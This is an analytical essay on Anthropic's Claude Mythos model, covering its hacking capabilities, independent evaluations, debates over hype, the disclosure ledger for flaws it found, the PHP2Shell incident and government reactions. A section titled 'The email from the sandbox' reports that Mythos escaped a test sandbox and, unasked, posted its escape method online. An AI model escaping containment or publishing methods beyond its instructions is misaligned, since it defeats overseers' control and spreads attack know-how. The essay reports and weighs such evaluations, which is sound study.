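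A less famous result is better evidence of a leap in capability. Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash in each run from one to five, with five meaning complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher. Mythos reached level five on ten separate, fully patched programs. Ten successes in roughly 7,000 runs is a low rate, but Mythos could not have remembered the answers or repeatedly exploited the same two flaws.

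Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos to find an attack overnight and had a working one by morning. This bears directly on uplift, which is what a model adds to a novice's abilities. But it is an anecdote, and they did not report how many such attempts failed.

### The email from the sandbox

The detail many readers remember also comes from a footnote. During a test, Anthropic put an early version of Mythos on a sealed-off computer that was supposed to reach only a few approved services. A simulated user told it to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge. Mythos got onto the wider internet and emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

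Anthropic called the unrequested posts the more concerning part. It also explained that the sealed computer was separate from the machines that ran the model, so Mythos had not escaped the company's control. Landymore's *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, in Futurism, put the sandwich detail directly under the headline. Tech Newsday reported that the model had gone online "without authorisation", although its instructions in the test were to break out. Understanding AI also opened with the sandwich but explained the instructions in the next paragraph.

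The researcher's whereabouts at lunchtime have no bearing on the risk. Anthropic could have foreseen how reporters would use that detail, because it had already seen how they used an invented engineer's affair.

Other journalists and commentators made the claims stronger. The trade publication Computing ran the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, but the word "unprecedented" does not appear in the British institute's post on its tests. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". He worried that every criminal and terrorist group might become able to hack any major infrastructure system, though none of Anthropic's showcase results involved a power grid or a water system.

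### The case that it was marketing

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), David Lie and Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, argued that Anthropic had given the public too little evidence to judge its decision. They called the announcement "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They most wanted to know how often Mythos reported flaws in code that was fine. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, so the model is much less useful to an attacker without those skills.

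Most of the flaws Anthropic described were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard tool can detect these errors as they happen, so it could confirm that the ones Mythos triggered were real. Carlini and colleagues reported no false positives among the flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. But the tool does not catch mistakes in a program's logic, such as letting the wrong person log in, and Anthropic did not give a false-positive rate for the model's unfiltered output.

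The 89% figure does not fill this gap, because it measures agreement about severity. Anthropic also sorted the reports first and sent the experts only the most severe. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless used the 198 reports to estimate that the remaining flaws would include more than a thousand critical ones "if these results hold", although reports selected this way are a poor guide to the rest.

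In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport (2026) accepted that AI had created real security problems but denied that Mythos had changed much. He pointed out that researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws they gave it, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with more than 500 zero-days. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Newport thought this looked like steady progress.

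He is right that the ability was not new, though many alarmed readers had assumed it was. His benchmark comparison is weaker. Mythos cut the share of unsolved CyberGym tasks by about half, from about 33% to 17%. CyberGym also doesn't test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, the skill where Anthropic claimed the largest gain.

Newport also counted some of his evidence more than once. He cited an experiment by the security company Aisle, a statement by the head of Hugging Face, and a remark by Schneier that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws. A commenter on his post noticed that the Hugging Face statement described the Aisle experiment. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), a review by a former penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Schneier relied mainly on the same experiment when he called Mythos marketing hype in a video. It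 adds that Schneier's LinkedIn page apparently lists him as an adviser to Aisle.

The commercial argument is harder to answer. On this account, Anthropic was short of computing power, presented the resulting limits on the release as a safety policy, and received worldwide publicity for it. The company's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and the shortage was severe enough that it had cut customers' usage limits at busy times. Understanding AI suggested that it probably could not have offered Mythos to everyone. A small launch also let Anthropic charge five times the price of Opus 4.6 and kept the model away from most competitors, who learn from every release.

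### The case for believing it

Defenders of the decision point to the revenue Anthropic gave up. Mythos was better than any other model at a wide range of programming tasks, and Anthropic withheld it from every customer who wanted it for ordinary work. However, the chips that Mythos did not use could serve paying users of other Claude models, so Anthropic lost only the difference between what the two would have earned. The decision would have been a costly signal if Anthropic had had spare computers to run Mythos on. Despite their complaints, Schneier and Lie counted the decision as "evidence of seriousness".

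Stronger support came from open-source maintainers who had no stake in Anthropic's launch. Willison had begun collecting their statements several days before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said his project used to receive obviously wrong reports written by AI. Then, he said, "something happened a month ago, and the world switched", and the reports became good. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours a day on a flood of reports, many of them "really good".

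Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement about it, but he thought the caution was justified in this case. The maintainers' evidence supports his view that the hazard was real, but not his view of Mythos itself. Few of the maintainers had seen Mythos, so most of the reports must have come from models that were already on sale.

Anthropic also printed hashes for more than a dozen unpublished flaws and attacks. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code or later produce a different document that matches it. Anthropic promised to publish each document after the software maker had time to fix the flaw, at most 135 days after reporting it. A hash proves nothing by itself, since the file behind it could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues admitted. But the promise set a date by which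 the public would find out whether the documents supported the claims, which would have been risky for a company with nothing to show.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued bluntly for withholding the model. His *Claude Mythos* says that selling it to "anyone with a credit card" would have given attackers zero-days for essentially all the software on Earth. That overstates what Anthropic had shown, but his reasoning about timing holds even for fewer flaws. Defenders have to write, test and install a fix for every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that somebody has not yet fixed, so a head start helps defenders more.

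### Aisle's smaller models

The experiment that many sceptics cited appeared within days of the announcement. Stanislav Fort of Aisle, which sells its own AI system for finding software flaws, took two of Anthropic's showcase examples and gave the relevant pieces of code to much smaller and cheaper models. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the smaller models "recovered much of the same analysis".

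One example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that lets an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network. All eight models detected it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to detect. One of the eight explained it fully, a second came close, and a third classified the code as secure.

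Anthropic had given Mythos a whole program to search, while Fort gave his models the faulty function and some background on how the program used it. For OpenBSD, he also told them to consider what happens when the numbers wrap round, which is central to the flaw. Fort acknowledged that he had not tested whether the models could find flaws on their own. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Fortune that the hard part was locating "weak points buried within millions of lines of code" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*).

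A reader then asked how the models would assess the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tested six of them on both versions, three times each, and published the results as an update. The models flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18, and only one model was right every time.

With those rates, a model is only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when there is one as when there isn't. If one function in a hundred had a flaw, a warning would raise the probability from 1% to about 1.5%, which is almost useless to someone searching a large program. Ordinary safe code would probably set off fewer false alarms than code in which a serious flaw was recently fixed. Still, Fort's headline result of eight out of eight means little without this second test.

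Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, used a method closer to Anthropic's. According to the forum review, it gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. Even when the researchers pointed them to the right function, the models mostly failed.

Aisle replied by building a program that feeds an entire codebase to small models piece by piece. Aisle's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, with models as small as the cheapest in the first experiment, and also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers the complaint about hand-picked code, at least for the easier flaw, although Aisle knew what it was looking for when it built the program. Aisle did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

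Neither experiment tested whether small models could carry out an attack. To attack FreeBSD, Mythos had to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of instructions through an opening that held about 300, so it split them across 15 requests. None of the models Fort tested proposed this. Several suggested plausible-looking alternatives, but he did not try them. He accepted that this kind of engineering distinguished a model like Mythos from smaller ones.

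Aisle's work therefore weakens Anthropic's suggestion that finding such flaws takes an exceptional model, at least when experts have built a good system around a cheaper one. It doesn't show that the danger is smaller. If anyone can download a model that finds a 17-year-old flaw that lets attackers into FreeBSD, keeping Mythos private protects less than Anthropic implied, and the underlying problem is worse. People who cited Aisle to call the warning hype mostly missed this.

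### Tests by people outside Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute published the most useful independent check within about a week. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. It estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

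Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site, though it got stuck on the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

In May, the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives the later results.

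| Model | Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Complete runs of "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported |

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's ability. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good at "The Last Ones", the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. The result on "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, makes it more likely that the newer version is really better.

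A larger limitation is that no security team was defending these networks. The models also began with access to the network and were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Many real organisations are poorly defended, so the finding is still serious, but it is much narrower than Friedman's fear about any major infrastructure system.

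Anthropic had published similar limits in its system card. In tests before the announcement, an early version of Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network but failed on an industrial one. It also found no new way to escape a properly configured, fully updated sandbox. One would expect a company that was informing the public to publish unflattering results like these, though few news stories mentioned them.

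The institute's measurements are also relevant to Newport's claim of steady progress. The institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, but the institute did not know whether they marked a new, faster one. Mythos solved even the longest tasks every time, so the tests could not measure its upper limit.

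XBOW, a company that uses AI to test clients' security, had ten experts examine Mythos. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. XBOW called it "a major advance" but found it much less impressive at judging threats and deciding which commands were safe to run. Mythos was also expensive, and GPT-5.5, when given more time, often matched or beat its results for less money.

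The gap was widest in building attacks. According to the forum review, on ExploitBench, which OpenAI later used to test Astra, Mythos gained full control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Anthropic had claimed its biggest advance in this skill, and the outside test supported that claim.

Stenberg had a less impressive experience with curl. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he stressed that Mythos had found only one vulnerability, and it was minor. Other AI tools had previously found a dozen or more in the same code, and he concluded that the excitement was a successful marketing stunt. His verdict is more credible because he had praised AI bug reports only weeks earlier. But curl is small and exceptionally well checked, and the other tools had already found the easier flaws. Firefox is far larger, and its developers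 credited Mythos with 271 of the 423 security flaws they fixed in April.

### From one restricted model to many

By April 17, according to Schneier and Lie, OpenAI had also announced a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that it would withhold from the general public. A restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber came later. The announcements could mean that a second company had independently found the same hazard, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to avoid appearing behind.

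The general version of GPT-5.5 was already on public sale when the British institute found that it matched the first version of Mythos on "The Last Ones". Anthropic had warned in April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and the ability to attack undefended networks spread within weeks. Other skills took longer. GPT-5.5 was still far behind Mythos on ExploitBench, and Astra did not get its perfect, though possibly inflated, score there until September.

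Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, about two months after the announcement. Willison (2026) was writing about it by June 10 and, after two days' use, called it "relentlessly proactive". Anthropic had said in April that it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model and then work towards a wider release. A critic could reply that Anthropic's worries faded as soon as a competitor was selling something similar.

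The form of the release supports Anthropic's account better. Anthropic gave ordinary customers Fable, with filters on dangerous requests, and kept the less restricted version for chosen users. In October 2026, it expanded its scheme for security professionals to three levels of access, each requiring an application. By then the models on offer included Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic says equals or exceeds its predecessor, Mythos 5, on the company's cybersecurity tests. If the restriction had existed only for publicity, Anthropic would have had little reason to keep it for later models that drew far less attention.

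Anthropic's Logan Graham predicted in May that Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" within a year compared with newer models. He was more worried that another developer might release a similarly capable model without safeguards, or let anyone download it. Fable's filters would offer no protection against such a model.

Anthropic's central claim, that Mythos was much better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks, has held up well in outside tests, as has its warning that others would soon catch up. Its implication that only Mythos could find old flaws has held up less well, because cheap models in a well-designed system could find at least one of them. The figure of 181 Firefox attacks was accurate but misled most readers. In April, Anthropic based its case for the severity of the "thousands" of flaws it said Mythos had found on 198 reports that it had not chosen at random.

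## Disclosing the software flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, but it could describe only a handful because the rest were still unfixed. It promised to reveal the others under coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the flaw once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Outsiders could therefore expect to check more of the claim over time.

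### How the 90-day deadline arose

Security researchers spent much of the 1990s arguing over what to do with the flaws they found. Some told only the software's maker or the CERT Coordination Center, which the US government had funded after a self-spreading program crippled thousands of computers in 1988. They thought publishing a flaw before a fix existed would mainly help attackers. Others believed in full disclosure and posted flaws on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with a working attack. They complained that companies ignored private reports for months or years, while users who hadn't heard of a flaw could do nothing about it.

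The compromise was to report a flaw privately and publish it after a deadline. CERT adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, chose 90 days in 2014 and soon published a Windows flaw before Microsoft had released a fix. Ninety days became the usual limit. Many finders also wait about a month after a patch before they publish technical details, because users need time to install it and attackers can learn a lot by comparing the old code with the new.

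### From a suspected flaw to a published one

Anthropic's process starts when a Claude model reports a distinct crash or suspected flaw in open-source software. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real, and rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical. The firm then writes a report for the people who maintain the software. In its May update on the project, Anthropic said it would publish details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one came sooner. Some maintainers prefer to get findings immediately, so Anthropic sends them findings that the outside firms haven't checked.

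Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of hashes, the short codes it used in April to commit itself to unpublished findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash is computed from a document that gives the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. When the waiting period ends, Anthropic publishes the document, so anyone can check that it has not raised a severity rating since posting the hash.

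A matching hash shows only that the document existed by the day its hash was published. It doesn't prove that Anthropic found the flaw on the date in the ledger, because that date comes from the company's own records. The rule that Anthropic never removes a hash is probably more useful, because it keeps every withdrawal visible. A company that could delete its mistakes would appear to have made none. Most candidate flaws, however, have never reached the ledger.

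### The figures from May

Project Glasswing gave chosen organisations access to Mythos. About 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own systems. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. There is no public list of the partners' findings. Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings inside the project, but Quartz (2026) reported that it relaxed the rule in May and let partners share them with regulators, maintainers and the public.

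Anthropic itself used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious (high or critical). By May 22, people had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, with the outside firms doing nearly all of the checking. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious. Mythos had overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws they checked.

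Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates that Mythos had rated serious and concluded that the scan was on track to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Like its April estimate, this projection holds only if the checked reports resembled the rest, and Anthropic did not explain how it had chosen the 1,752 it checked. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber doubted that the 90.6% rate would hold across all 23,019 candidates, though Anthropic's projection covered only the 6,202. Even if every unchecked report proved worthless, Mythos would have found 1,094 serious flaws in a few months, which is a remarkable result.

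Few of the flaws had patches. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, noted that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and maintainers had fixed 97. Those 1,596 came from the separate open-source scan, although the Alliance described them as part of the partners' ten thousand. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic withholding the details.

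Anthropic gave three reasons: most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overwhelmed. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the ones that take longest to fix.

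### Why the ledger does not settle the true-positive rate

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, went through the ledger after Anthropic updated it in late August. Anthropic's total had reached 26,153 candidate flaws, of which 2,736 were in the ledger, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). VulnCheck has a commercial interest in showing that a free source is unreliable, but anyone could repeat Garrity's counts.

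| Status in the ledger | Findings | Share of the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, with no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 77% |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 7% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 9% |
| Fixed | 202 | 7% |
| Duplicate | 2 | under 1% |

Anthropic claimed a true-positive rate of 91.4%. Garrity questioned this because the ledger contained more withdrawals than fixes. Withdrawals made up 9% of the whole ledger, which seems to fit Anthropic's claim almost exactly, but they made up 55% of the resolved cases (245 of 449).

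Neither figure measures the true-positive rate, because 84% of the cases were still pending. The share withdrawn would stay at 9% if all of those turned out to be real, and would rise to 93% if Anthropic had to withdraw them all.

The 55% is probably also too high, because dismissing a false report is quicker than fixing a real flaw. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reports are real, and after a few months Anthropic has withdrawn 60 of the 100 false ones and maintainers have fixed 50 of the 900 real ones. Withdrawals would then make up 60 of the 110 resolved cases, or 55%, even though only 10% of the reports were false.

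Anthropic withdraws an entry from the ledger if the finding was a false alarm, but also if the flaw was already known or if an edit to the document gave it a new hash. When Anthropic calculates its true-positive rate, it counts known flaws as real, along with flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, so the same finding can be a true positive in its statistics and a withdrawal in the ledger.

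A fair test would follow every report from a given month until someone had accepted or rejected it. The ledger may eventually allow this, though it was poorly kept at first. In June, VulnCheck noticed that the ledger listed 27 fixed flaws, while Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories, and that it omitted the FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement. Garrity later found that the dashboard reported 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202.

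Mythos's findings in curl, the data-transfer tool, included a much higher share of false alarms than Anthropic's average. Garrity recounts that Mythos reported five findings, of which curl's developers judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a real vulnerability. If 90% of findings were real in all software, the chance of three or more false alarms in five would be under 1%. But the share of findings that are real depends on the software as well as the model, and earlier tools had left few real flaws in curl to find.

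On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave newer totals on November 2. The table compares them with the May figures.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked | 1,752 (rated serious only) | 6,376 (all grades) |
| Real, among those checked | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

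Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, twice the share in May. The 94.2% figure covers only what the outside firms reviewed, and 63% of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through that review. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, but an acknowledgement is only a reply and doesn't show that they agreed with the report.

The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real but had passed on only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not fix, but Anthropic acknowledged that many confirmed flaws were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them. Other people can find these flaws in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

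Anthropic also lowered three of its totals in November, including the number of flaws reported, after discovering that many findings were duplicates. The correction counts in Anthropic's favour because it made the results look less impressive.

### Who decides how serious a flaw is?

Anthropic's headline claims concerned serious flaws, so the severity ratings matter as much as the true-positive rate. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

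The outside firms agreed with Claude much more often. On Anthropic's November chart of 1,868 findings, the firms gave exactly the same grade as Claude 88% of the time, close to the 89% Anthropic reported for 198 findings in April. Claude rated 77% of the flaws on the chart as serious, and the firms rated 76% as serious. They disagreed mainly about the top grade, with the firms confirming only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings.

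The chart probably makes Claude's severity ratings look more accurate than they are. Of the findings in the chart that Claude rated serious, the firms agreed with the rating for 96%, but in May they had agreed for only 69% of the real flaws that Mythos rated serious. The chart omits findings that are not in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws when reporting, so flaws that a firm downgraded may be missing because they are still waiting to be reported.

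Maintainers know which parts of their code an attacker can reach, and Anthropic's policy is generally to accept their rating in a dispute. But they also have a reason to prefer lower ratings, since a critical flaw is embarrassing and means urgent work. The findings they have rated are a small and possibly unusual group, mostly those with published advisories. Still, the gap between 91.5% and 51.3% is large enough that Anthropic's counts of serious flaws are best treated as the high end of a range.

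### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Coordinated disclosure works only if attackers neither find the flaw themselves nor hear about it before the patch. Both conditions failed, at least in part, for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose language is known.

According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had noticed signs of one of the PHP flaws in 2024. If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody could show how an attacker would exploit this, and every proposed repair would have caused other problems, so the work stalled for months.

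On August 11, 2026, a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported that an attacker could use a fault in PHP to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, but it credited Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz with making the full danger clear.

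The repair took ten weeks. The plan was to give the largest web hosts their fixes first and tell everyone else on October 22. On October 20, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' identifiers and the range of affected versions (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The user had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The PHP Foundation accused the company Chainguard of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*).

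PHP's developers brought the release forward to October 21. The European Union's computer emergency team advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to consider disconnecting their websites from the internet. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline that day.

Some attackers had started before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt on October 17, four days before the patches (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reported much wider activity soon after the release. A week later, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in a campaign against targets in four countries.

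The mass break-ins that many experts expected did not happen in those first days. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) argued that the embargo had largely held and that defenders were lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle the question, because it would be expected whether the danger was exaggerated or the emergency patching worked.

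Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That account fits the known dates, but it omits the developer who noticed the fault in 2024. It also offers little reassurance to anyone whose server was attacked before a patch was public.

Whittaker thought the early attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. AI makes independent discovery more likely. If there is a 1% chance each week that an attacker finds a given flaw, the total chance over the ten weeks of the PHP repair is about 10%. If AI raised the weekly chance to 10%, the total would be about 65%. AI also makes a leaked hint more useful, because an attacker who learns only that PHP has such a flaw can set many copies of a model to look for it. The October attackers may not have used AI, but Calif and OpenAI had shown how easily two groups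 can find the same flaw.

One response is to shorten the deadlines, as Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* does. For reports made from January 2027, the 90 days will fall to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days. The ten weeks PHP took would have exceeded even the extended limit, though the policy allows exceptions for unusually difficult repairs. Shorter deadlines also put more pressure on the volunteers who had asked Anthropic to slow down.

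More help for maintainers might do more good. In June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects, as *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported.

### Could companies disclose a capability the same way?

Anthropic applied the same idea to the model itself by giving defenders a head start with Mythos. The comparison with a software flaw is only partly useful, because a capability can't be patched. After OpenBSD fixed its 27-year-old flaw, the attack no longer worked on updated machines. No such fix exists for AI models' ability to find other flaws, and a company's safeguards cover only its own model.

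Hacking is the easiest case, because defenders receive a list of software flaws to fix. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company would have no such list to send. Governments could improve vaccines or the screening of DNA orders, but that takes years, and it would be hard to tell when they had done enough for the company to release the model.

A deadline for disclosing a software flaw also depends on the finder and the maker being different organisations. A maker that would like to play down a flaw knows that the finder can publish it. An AI company usually both makes the model and finds its dangerous capabilities, so nobody else can publish what the company would rather keep quiet unless outside testers have full access and the right to publish.

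Rivals can also make the delay less useful, as OpenAI did within weeks of the Mythos announcement, so a long private period may protect the public only from the most cautious company.

Several proposals would have companies tell governments first. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a central office to collect evidence of dangerous capabilities from developers and others who find it, and pass it to the agencies able to respond. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposed that companies also share safety information with other developers and independent experts.

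An executive order by President Biden in October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the US government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California now requires large developers to send its emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

Private reporting would let officials compare companies' claims, which the public can seldom do. But governments also break into computers, and the United States has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. Officials who learned of a powerful new model would be similarly tempted to keep what they learned secret and use it for spying.

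The public would also have to trust that officials had checked the claims. A company could help by publishing a separate hash of each part of its report on the day it sent the report, so that people could check any part it released later against the original. A single hash of the whole report could confirm only the complete document. There would also have to be a deadline for telling the public something, since otherwise the report could stay private for good.

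## What governments did after the Mythos announcement

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the US government no longer required AI companies to share their safety tests with it, because President Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Weeks after that revocation, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. But within four months of the Mythos announcement, the administration had signed an order on testing new models and forced two of Anthropic's models offline for more than two weeks.

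### The charge of fear-mongering

The White House had distrusted Anthropic's warnings well before Mythos. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had earlier explained the GPT-2 decision to Congress, shared an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's or industry's interests. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

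Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman sided with him, according to Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

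Sacks made two claims: that Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of AI, and that it did so to get rules that suited it. Either could be true without the other, since a company can profit from a rule that addresses a real danger.

### The first days

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They had called the meeting at short notice, though many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event.

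The UK AI Security Institute had not yet published its tests of Mythos. Anthropic said it had discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials before the launch. None of the examples in Anthropic's announcement involved an attack on a bank. The closest was a browser attack that would let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

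Calling the meeting was reasonable even on this evidence, because it took only a few hours of the executives' time and officials needed to think only that Anthropic's claim had a modest chance of being true. The meeting therefore does not show that officials had confirmed the claim. If they were relying on what Anthropic had told them, anyone who treated their alarm as further evidence was counting the company's word twice.

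Three days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own and said it was waiting for better safeguards. Hassett may have been describing a private understanding, or claiming some credit for a decision the company had already made.

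The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms that day to discuss Mythos, and the Bank of England was planning a meeting with bank and insurance executives. Britain was better placed than most countries to check Anthropic's claims, because its AI Security Institute already tested leading models before release by voluntary agreement. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models. In August, it was unclear whether any foreign government would get early access to models under a new American scheme, and the EU declined to comment for Axios's article *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

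### From a 90-day review to a 30-day one

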